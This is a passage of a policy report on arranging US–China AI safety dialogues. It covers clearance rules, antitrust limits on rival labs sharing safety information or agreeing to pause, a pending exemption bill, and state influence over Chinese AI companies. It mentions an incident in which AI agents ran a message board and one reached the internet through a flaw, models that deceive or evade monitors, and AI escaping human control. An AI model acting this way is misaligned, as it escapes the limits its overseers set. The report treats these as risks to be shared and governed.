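"Clearance" means permission from the company and a check on whether the government also needs to approve. The researcher shouldn't seek permission to raise the last three items at this meeting. If the safeguard weakness also affects other companies' models, the researcher's company can warn those developers privately. The two governments' new channel for AI incidents might eventually be a better place to raise some hacking results.

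Discussing a published score can lead to questions about unpublished results. If a Chinese participant asks whether the next model does better, "I can't discuss that" is a safe answer only if the researcher gives it every time, whatever the truth is. If the researcher says "no" when the answer is no and declines to comment otherwise, declining reveals that the answer is yes.

Clearing staff to discuss near misses could do the most good. For example, after one of its teams noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, OpenAI could have cleared a one-sentence warning about the board that left out the model, its scores and the flaw that let an agent reach the internet. But someone would have had to recognise that the episode mattered before anyone could ask permission to describe it.

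A Chinese researcher would sort some of the items differently. A safety score that a state institute had measured but not published might be a work secret, in which case the company's permission to share it would not be enough. Merely asking a government office for clearance could draw attention to the researcher. An American interested in Chinese test results would do better to ask about published ones, and to send the questions well before the meeting.

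## Can rival companies discuss safety without breaking competition law?

Rival companies can lawfully discuss most safety topics, such as published tests, past accidents and the rules they want from governments. They can get into legal trouble if they agree to hold back a product, or share information that helps them predict each other's business decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with DeepSeek and Alibaba, so employees of two American companies could break the law at a dialogue without involving any Chinese participants.

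### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Anyone who brings a case must prove that the companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

The agreement can be unwritten and non-binding. If one executive says "we'll hold our next model until March if you do" and the other nods, that can be enough. Courts can also infer an agreement from what companies do later, although the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one. If Anthropic and Google both postponed a model in May because each reacted separately to the same alarming test result, neither would have broken Section 1. But a court would be more suspicious if their staff had discussed delays at a private meeting in April, and it could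 order them to testify even if the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule.

Courts then judge most agreements between competitors by one of two tests. The per se rule makes some agreements illegal whatever their purpose or benefits, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which usually has three steps. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harmed competition, the companies show that it also helped competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

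The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all enforce the law. A customer who wins can collect three times the damages. Individuals can go to prison for up to 10 years, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for blatant cartels.

Speaking in a personal capacity is only a partial defence. It is weaker for a chief executive, who can promise a release date on the company's behalf, than for an engineer who has no say over release dates. An organisation can also be liable for what its volunteers do. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on the society's safety committee, one of whom worked for a boiler-parts maker, used an official letter to suggest that a rival's safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable because the volunteers had appeared to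 speak for it. A convenor that publishes safety recommendations in its own name might run a similar risk.

### When sharing information is enough

Companies can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price or a release date. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a customer. Each company remained free to charge what it liked, but the Supreme Court found that the exchange had stabilised prices and was therefore illegal. Courts now generally judge such exchanges by the rule of reason. They worry most about information that is recent or about the future, identifies a particular company, and is hidden from customers.

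Suppose a Google employee tells an OpenAI employee that Google will delay its next model by three months to fix a safeguard. OpenAI no longer has to hurry, so it can test its own model for longer and put off a price cut it had planned in order to compete with Google. Someone worried about safety would welcome the extra testing, but a competition lawyer would see that a private tip had led OpenAI to compete less hard.

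A near miss from last year is much less sensitive, and so is a method for testing whether a model can deceive people, unless it reveals what a company plans to sell. Companies have been careful even with this kind of information. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models in 2025, they tested only models that were already public. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may have been one reason. The companies may also have wanted to protect their trade secrets.

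### Why a safety motive is a weak defence

The Supreme Court's decision in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows how a court might treat companies that agree to delay dangerous models. The NCAA, the association that runs American college sports, had limited how many football games colleges could show on television. Courts would normally condemn such an output restriction under the per se rule. But the Court used the rule of reason because colleges must agree on some things, such as the number of players, to have a sport at all. Felstead notes that courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of agreement.

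AI companies could argue that no court has experience with a pause triggered by a safety test. They would struggle to argue that they need one another to make a product, since each company can release a chatbot alone. Even if they avoided the per se rule, they might still lose under the rule of reason, as the association did because its limits had raised prices and reduced the number of televised games.

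The more serious problem comes from *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for jobs on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good, so engineers had to ask Congress for an exception.

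AI companies that said "racing is dangerous, so we agreed to stop" would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They would do better to argue that their agreement improved competition. That argument would work for a shared test, which lets customers compare products, but it is much harder to see how a delay helps customers choose.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) offers a possible reply. A catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so competition for customers can't be expected to prevent it. A court might therefore be more lenient than it was with the engineers. But the engineers had also warned of danger to the public, and a company's lawyer has to decide whether the chance of leniency is worth years of litigation.

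### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and similar models, and would not publish related research. Other developers would be told and would pause similar work. They would all investigate the danger, add precautions and restart only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, and Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on what the companies promise.

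| Version | What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to test their models, notify one another and pause | High, because a court could treat it as an output restriction and apply the per se rule |
| Mutual auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor says that any company's model has failed | Uncertain; separate contracts and objective tests help, but one company's failure still stops its rivals |
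| Pausing requirement | They obey a law that requires a pause | None from obeying the law |

Separate contracts may protect companies less than they seem to. Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to stop selling certain toys to discount warehouse clubs, and assured each of them that its rivals were doing the same. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had conspired with each other through the retailer. An auditor or a dialogue's convenor could have the same effect by telling each AI company that the others have promised to pause.

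Each feature that would make a pause work also makes it riskier in court. Companies would want to know that their rivals had promised to stop and had done so, and that any company that broke its promise would be penalised. Felstead points out that such promises, checks and penalties are all evidence of an agreement. Anthropic suggested in 2026 that it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and said that a meaningful pause would need companies in several countries. It can lawfully say so in an essay, but negotiating the terms with OpenAI and DeepSeek at a private meeting could be illegal.

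OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but helping presumably requires the other company's consent, and that could turn the promise into an agreement to restrict output. The promise may never matter, because the charter is so vague about when it applies.

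A law is therefore the safest route to a joint pause. Researchers at a dialogue can write a report recommending that governments require a pause after a model fails a particular test. Company staff can explain whether the test is practical, but they should not promise one another that their companies will pause if governments do nothing.

### How much guidance do companies have?

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines explaining how they would treat cooperation between competitors. These included "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

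On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into whether to write new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called the inquiry "timely and welcome" in its comment, and several other groups asked the agencies to cover AI safety. The agencies do not appear to have published any new guidelines since. In November 2026, most of the antitrust experts quoted on AI safety cooperation in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still asking for guidance.

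The lack of guidance has affected even the Frontier Model Forum, which exists to help AI developers cooperate. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had to be cautious even when discussing how to detect distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony in support of a new law. It was written by people who helped develop that law and so have a reason to emphasise the problem, but it also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries keep companies apart.

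Two existing procedures are of limited use for a dialogue. Companies can ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan in a business review letter, but this often takes months. Under a 1984 law on joint research, which Congress later expanded, courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government owe only ordinary damages if they lose. But the law doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, and it works better for formal projects with a contract than for a two-day conversation in Singapore.

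### The suit over "pacing the frontier"

On September 12, 2026, the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. Six days later, subscribers to their companies' products sued in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people brought the case on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the leaders agreed progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

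Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the plaintiffs are from Florida and California. There seems to be no public report of a ruling in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, so the lawsuit doesn't yet show that the companies did anything illegal.

The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that the companies had agreed on specific limits. Four executives who publicly say that slower progress would be good may share an opinion without having promised anything. But the four public statements led customers to sue within a week, and a leaked account of a private meeting about release dates could easily lead to another suit.

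The executives disagreed about how much the law prevents. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate the companies' discussions, or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. They may have had different conversations in mind, since current law makes it much easier for companies to compare safety practices than to agree to slow down.

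### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies share information and help one another with serious AI security risks. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, joined by two members of the House, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill lists six kinds of risk, including AI that helps people build biological weapons, escapes human control or improves itself dangerously. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI, as long as they first tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict.

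The companies would not need the department's approval, but if someone sued them, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and almost entirely for the security purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop them if their plan was likely to increase overall risk.

The bill's protection for information sharing excludes "exchanges of price or cost information". This matters for a dialogue because the cost of a safeguard is one of the most useful things company staff know. An employee who told rivals how much a monitoring system costs to run might not be protected, so it would be safer to publish the figure first.

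The bill's chances are unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, but there is no sign that Congress has enacted it. The bill also borrows definitions from a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, which Congress has extended only until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). If that law lapses, Congress could avoid confusion by writing the definitions into the new bill.

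Supporters see the 2015 law as a model. In 2014, the agencies said publicly that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Just Security, companies stayed nervous until Congress acted, because the agencies' statement couldn't protect them from private suits or state law. However, the 2015 law is a better precedent for the bill's rules on sharing information than for its rules on delays, because an agreement to delay AI models requires companies to withhold products, which a warning about a virus normally doesn't.

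The Trump administration has been unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means protecting an established business from competitors. Ferguson had wanted to keep the old guidelines, but he may not approve of a pause. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits themselves.

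Other critics come from the left. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Many of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also oppose an exemption, even though the Chamber is a business lobby. One of them cited a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as joint research, and they settled without a trial. In another case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared losing sales to plastic pipe, so they recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic pipe out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

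The Chamber's experts had other objections. One thought that AI developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, so the government should regulate them directly. Another feared that if a court weighed safety against competition, it would soon have to weigh many other social goals. Two doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, and one of them added that guidance is easier to amend or withdraw.

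These are good reasons to reject a broad exemption, but weaker reasons to reject protection for sharing warnings about specific dangers, since sharing them takes no product away from customers. Joint delays are a harder case. The bill would keep the companies' notices to the Justice Department secret, so customers might never learn that competitors had agreed to delay a model. Publishing each notice after a few months would make abuse easier to catch.

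### Would the bill protect a conversation with a Chinese company?

The bill might protect exchanges with Chinese companies, but an American company would be unwise to rely on it. The bill covers exchanges between "non-Federal entities", a term it takes from a 2015 law. That law's definition includes private companies and their employees, and doesn't require them to be American. But it excludes any "foreign power", which includes foreign governments and organisations they direct and control.

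Read literally, this could include a privately owned Chinese company such as DeepSeek, as long as the Chinese government didn't direct and control it. A state university or laboratory would be much harder to include. An American company that claimed the exemption might therefore have to persuade a court that the Chinese government didn't control the company it was talking to.

In the bill, "covered nation" means China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, according to Just Security. The bill uses the term to describe threats, such as a covered nation stealing or distilling an American model. It doesn't bar companies based in those countries from taking part in an exchange. A warning to Alibaba that a certain type of model can evade its monitors might qualify, because loss of control is a listed risk wherever it happens.

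But the sponsors obviously had a different purpose. "Communist China is working every day to steal our technology", Senator Jim Banks said when his office announced the bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A court that considered this purpose might interpret the exemption narrowly. The government could also try to stop the exchange by arguing that it would help China develop dangerous AI. And any company that receives information must use it for security and have internal controls against other uses, but an American court could not easily check whether a company in Hangzhou was complying.

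Even if a court accepted the exchange, the bill would protect the company only from antitrust law. The export rules and confidentiality agreements would still apply.

### What changes when Chinese companies are present?

Even if companies meet abroad, the US Sherman Act can apply to conduct that has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce. If Anthropic and Moonshot agreed in Geneva to delay their next models, the delay would affect both companies' American customers.

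If its government ordered it to join a pause, the Chinese company might have a defence that an American company joining voluntarily would lack. Chinese vitamin C manufacturers used this defence when American buyers accused them of agreeing to limit exports and raise prices. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to coordinate. A jury found against them, but in 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the judgment of about $147 million, out of respect for China's legal system.

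American law also makes each member of an illegal agreement liable for all the damages, and a member that pays can't make the others contribute. A Chinese company may have few assets in the United States for a court to seize. An American company in the same agreement could therefore end up paying three times the damages the two caused together.

European law would matter too, because these companies sell in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. In a 2009 case about mobile phone companies, the EU's top court held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish a concerted practice. If a company hears a rival's plans and carries on doing business, the court presumes that it used what it heard. An employee who hears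 something improper should therefore object and leave.

In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after carmakers used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. AI companies could make the same mistake by treating an agreed minimum safety test as a maximum. If they all promised to run the same five tests and no others, they would restrict competition and make their models less safe.

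Article 101 allows some restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress. The companies must show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that plenty of competition remains. A joint project to build a better test could probably meet all three conditions. A pause by all the leading developers would have great difficulty meeting the last.

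China's Anti-Monopoly Law can also apply to an agreement made at a meeting outside China if it restricts competition in the Chinese market. The law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit production or restrict the development of new technology or products, and an AI pause would fit that description closely. Fines range from 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales. The law has exceptions for research, common standards and public interests such as environmental protection and disaster relief. It does not mention AI safety, but companies could argue that safety counts as a public interest.

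American companies also have to consider how China's regulator might use competition law in a trade dispute. In September 2025, during US–China trade talks, the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the law over an acquisition. An American AI company with few Chinese customers has less to lose than Nvidia, but Chinese companies such as Alibaba or Moonshot would have to take the regulator's view seriously.

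### Can companies petition governments together?

US law strongly protects companies that jointly petition their government. The Supreme Court established this in two cases in the 1960s, the first involving railways that campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. Competitors may lobby together even if they hope a new law will damage a rival. The protection doesn't cover private deals the companies make while preparing a petition, or sham petitions, such as endless baseless complaints filed to delay a competitor.

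AI companies can therefore sign a letter asking Congress to require a pause. Even the plaintiffs in the September suit say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But the companies can't agree with each other to pause while Congress considers the request.

Participants in a US–China dialogue would often want to address both governments, as the Beijing delegates did in October 2025. American courts have disagreed about whether the protection covers petitions to foreign governments. A cautious group could publish one set of recommendations, which the American companies would send to Washington and the Chinese companies to Beijing. This would also reduce any worry about the Logan Act.

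### Five agenda items, ranked by risk

The five agenda items below, for a hypothetical closed meeting of staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Moonshot, are ranked from least to most risky. The ranking is a judgement based only on US antitrust law, and assumes that Congress hasn't passed the Schiff–Banks bill.

| Rank | Agenda item | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparing published methods for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Very low | The information is public, and each company still chooses its own tests |
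| 2 | Drafting a request for both governments to require incident reports | Low | US law protects joint petitions to the US government; petitions to China are less certain |
| 3 | Describing a past near miss and how the company fixed it | Low to moderate | Others can learn from it without knowing future plans, but the details could reveal an unreleased product |
| 4 | Saying what a safeguard will cost and how long it will delay the next model | High | Rivals could use this to set their own prices and release dates |
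| 5 | Agreeing not to release a new model before a certain date | Very high | A court could treat this as an output restriction and find it illegal per se |

Discussion can drift from one item to another. Suppose participants are comparing published tests, and someone from OpenAI says that no responsible company would release a model that failed one of them. That is an opinion, but if someone from Anthropic replies, "We won't if you won't", and the Alibaba employee agrees, they have moved from the first item to something close to the fifth. The chair should stop the discussion there and record that nobody has agreed to anything.

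The fourth item is the hardest to give up, because outsiders can only guess at these costs. An independent researcher could collect the figures separately from each company and publish only an average, using old data from enough companies that nobody could work out a rival's numbers. If only the four companies in the room contributed, each could subtract its own figure and closely estimate the rest, so the researcher would need to include others.

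## Whom do Chinese company staff represent?

DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies controlled by their founders, but the Chinese government can pressure them in ways outsiders rarely see. Their engineers are probably giving personal opinions when they answer technical questions, such as whether a test catches deceptive models. On chip controls or censorship, hardly any Chinese employee could safely contradict the government in front of foreigners, so their answers reveal little about what they think. American staff have government ties too, though they are far freer to oppose their government in public.

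### Private companies and state laboratories

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu are private companies. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory also train and test models, but they are research institutes that depend on the state. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a firm that traces ownership through Chinese corporate records, describes BAAI as a state-controlled non-profit and the Shanghai laboratory as state-backed. Researchers at both institutes have more in common with staff at an American national laboratory than with engineers at Google, so a convenor who wants a company's view should not count them as industry participants.

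State funding doesn't mean these researchers simply repeat the government's views. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published unflattering safety results for Chinese models, and Zhang Hongjiang, a former chairman of BAAI, is one of China's best-known advocates of regulation to keep AI under human control.

Many people also have ties to more than one kind of institution. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, still teaches there. WireScreen reviewed the careers of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked for Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory in Beijing.

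### Party organisations inside companies

The Chinese Communist Party expects its members to form a party organisation in any workplace with at least three of them, and company law requires employers to accommodate it. The legal basis dates from 1993, according to China Observers' *Private Enterprise Under Xiconomics*. Some of these organisations mostly run study sessions and volunteer days, while others have a say in management. A convenor can therefore infer very little about a particular Alibaba engineer from the existence of a party committee at the company. It would be more useful to know whether the party secretary also holds a senior management job.

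Seven of the 52 people on WireScreen's list were Communist Party members. Six of them were officials or laboratory directors, and the other was a chief executive. But membership isn't always public. Few people outside China knew that Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, was a member until the party's main newspaper mentioned it in 2018.

Scholars disagree about how much control the party has over private companies. Johnson's *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector* describes a "massive structural undertaking", begun in 2021, to restore the party's authority over the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) instead describes a cycle in which the government regulated AI lightly until early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, and then eased its controls to help the economy. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 began a fourth period whose direction was harder to predict. If the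 cycle is real, an employee could speak more freely at one round of a dialogue than at the next.

### State shareholdings

Government bodies own stakes, usually minority ones, in most of the leading Chinese start-ups. The percentages below are WireScreen's August 2026 figures for each company's main Chinese business, except for Zhipu, where they are for the listed company.

| Company | Who controls it | Stake held by government bodies |
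|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Its founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

The size of a government stake is a poor guide to its influence. Moonshot has the largest government stake of the three, but eighteen bodies share it indirectly, through funds and partnerships. The largest holder, with 7.4%, is the national pension fund, which presumably cares most about its returns. DeepSeek's tiny government stake may matter more. When the company raised money in June 2026, the commercial investors reportedly accepted shares without votes, so a national AI fund became the only outside investor with a vote. Liang still kept control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

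DeepSeek's position has since changed. In October it raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), and state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology outlet summarising a report in The Information. Company records confirm that two state telecoms operators, China Mobile and China Telecom, were among the investors (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). The 27% is a share of the money raised, not of the company, and it is unclear whether these investors have voting rights.

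The government can also buy a "golden share", a stake of around 1% that comes with special rights such as a seat on the board. A fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023, and a similar investor had already put a director on the board of ByteDance's main Chinese business.

Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025) examines company constitutions, contracts and policy documents. It concludes that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences major decisions through board seats and preferred shares, while founders run the business from day to day. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every form of influence. An official's phone call, for example, wouldn't appear in them. The shareholdings show that the state has a financial interest in these companies and, in some cases,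 a board seat that lets officials ask questions, but they don't show that anyone tells staff what to say at a safety dialogue.

### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anthropic had laws like this in mind when it stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies.

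The law makes it reasonable to assume that anything said to a Chinese participant could reach the security services. An officer could ask even a participant who isn't a spy about the trip afterwards, and refusing to answer would be very difficult. But the law is not evidence that officers question everyone who attends a dialogue, or that they would care about most of what they heard. It also requires the services to act lawfully and respect people's rights, though a citizen has little chance of enforcing that against them in court.

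Article 7 is a weak reason to exclude company staff in particular, since it applies equally to the Tsinghua professors who have attended these dialogues for years. But company staff are more likely to understand the technical value of a careless remark, so an officer might learn more from questioning them.

### Permission to release a model

A company needs approval to offer many AI products to the public in China, though there is no general licence for training a model. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must put a chatbot that could influence public opinion through a security assessment and register it with the internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, but it works much like a licence, because they can test the product and hold up its launch. Much of the testing concerns political content. The rules exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer to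 the public in mainland China.

A company's policy staff deal with the regulator regularly and may know its officials well. They know an annoyed official could delay their next product, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing the government abroad. There seems to be no public case of a regulator punishing a company for what an employee said in a dialogue. Companies depend on the regulator's goodwill to get their products approved, but this doesn't show that the regulator approves their staff's opinions.

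### Permission to travel

Travel limits affect dialogues more directly. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Some employers asked top researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

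China had long restricted travel by academics and managers of state companies. Nusca (2026) points out in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that focusing on AI and including private companies were new, and that it was unclear whether the limits depended on a person's rank or role. The government had also stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, from leaving China after Meta agreed to buy the company.

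In September the government told some technology leaders that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site that summarised Bloomberg's report, stressed that this was not a blanket ban and that nobody outside the government knew how many families it covered.

Separately from these informal limits, a regulation that took effect on September 15 lets ministries stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken export or technology rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, write that officials can't use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. Officials must also normally explain the decision in writing, except in national security cases or criminal investigations. That exception could easily cover an AI researcher. Chong Ja Ian,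 a political scientist in Singapore, warned that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

If a senior DeepSeek researcher attends a meeting in Geneva, some official has therefore probably approved the trip. Approval means that the government expected the visit to be harmless or useful, not that it wrote the researcher's remarks. But the need for approval affects who comes. Officials may never give permission to someone they consider outspoken, and the foreigners at the meeting may never know that the person wanted to attend. The Chinese participants at the 2024 Venice dialogue included Zhipu's Tang Jie, but that meeting predates these limits and may not be a good guide to who could travel now.

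### Evidence that companies act for themselves

The leaders of Chinese AI companies disagree with one another in public, and sometimes say things awkward for the government. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates remarks that leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent made at a Beijing conference in January 2026. Zhipu's Tang Jie said that American models might be pulling further ahead, and that success with open models had led Chinese developers to flatter themselves. Alibaba's Lin Junyang estimated that the United States had perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China, and said that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought that too few people in China were willing to take big research risks.

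They also differ about the dangers. At the same conference, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin argued that fear should not stop the development of artificial general intelligence, because giving it up would limit what human civilisation could achieve. Zhipu's Zhang Peng had signed the call to ban superintelligence three months earlier. This disagreement suggests that the two men were not both repeating a government position.

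The companies compete hard for customers and researchers. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen studied, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and it builds models that compete with theirs. The state doesn't always take the companies' side. In September, China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing their users' prompts to Claude, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site. American agencies believed that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but the investigation suggests that the government didn't approve of everything the two companies were doing.

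### Who signed which safety promises?

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and to plan what they would do if a model crossed them. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had also approached other Chinese companies. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

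Zhipu's signature is good evidence that Chinese companies didn't all act alike, but weaker evidence that Zhipu acted without asking anyone. People often take its decision to sign as a sign of independence, because a government that wanted its industry to sign could presumably have got more than one company to do so. But Zhipu does a lot of business with the Chinese state, so it may have had better access than its rivals to officials who could say whether signing was acceptable.

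Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises in December 2024. They agreed to try to make their own models misbehave before others did, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up safety teams. They made these commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, and a think tank under the same ministry announced them. An employee who describes the commitments at a dialogue is therefore describing company promises that officials helped arrange.

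The alliance is more than a mouthpiece, though. Singer notes that its working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Officials led those groups, but companies had a chance to influence rules they would have to follow. Singer thinks the 2024 commitments could foreshadow regulation in the same way.

It is hard to tell how far companies have kept these promises. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Zhipu missed that deadline. The Chinese commitments put less weight on thresholds, which makes it harder for outsiders to catch a company breaking them. In one visible sign of progress, DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety test results, partly in response to reviewers' comments.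 But nobody has shown that the commitments caused this. A company employee could help a lot by explaining what, if anything, changed at work after the company signed.

China also set up the China AI Safety and Development Association around the time of the Paris summit, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The association is a network that includes Tsinghua, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. It has no power to make companies keep their promises. It could help a convenor find Chinese experts whom officials already trust, but anyone found through it would look less like a private individual.

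### Zhipu and the US Entity List

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the Chinese company with the longest record of signing safety statements, on its Entity List. The department said that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military, which Zhipu denied. The Wire China described Zhipu as the first of China's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, to be listed. The department added BAAI in March 2025.

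An American convenor can still invite Zhipu staff. The listing controls exports to the company, and WireScreen found that the United States had not personally sanctioned any of the people in its report. It is legal to meet Tang Jie, debate with him and give him a published paper. Unpublished technical material could require a licence, so the convenor should have a lawyer check any such material before sending it to participants, and should warn the American engineers not to share other unpublished technical details in discussion.

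The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it considers linked to China's military, and added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. That list mainly affects defence contracts and doesn't impose the same export rule. But a member of Congress may not care about the difference, and American companies may refuse to send staff to a meeting with anyone on either list. Excluding every listed organisation would avoid these problems, but would also rule out Zhipu, Alibaba and BAAI, whose staff include some of the Chinese experts most willing to talk about safety.

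### Do state ties make a participant more or less useful?

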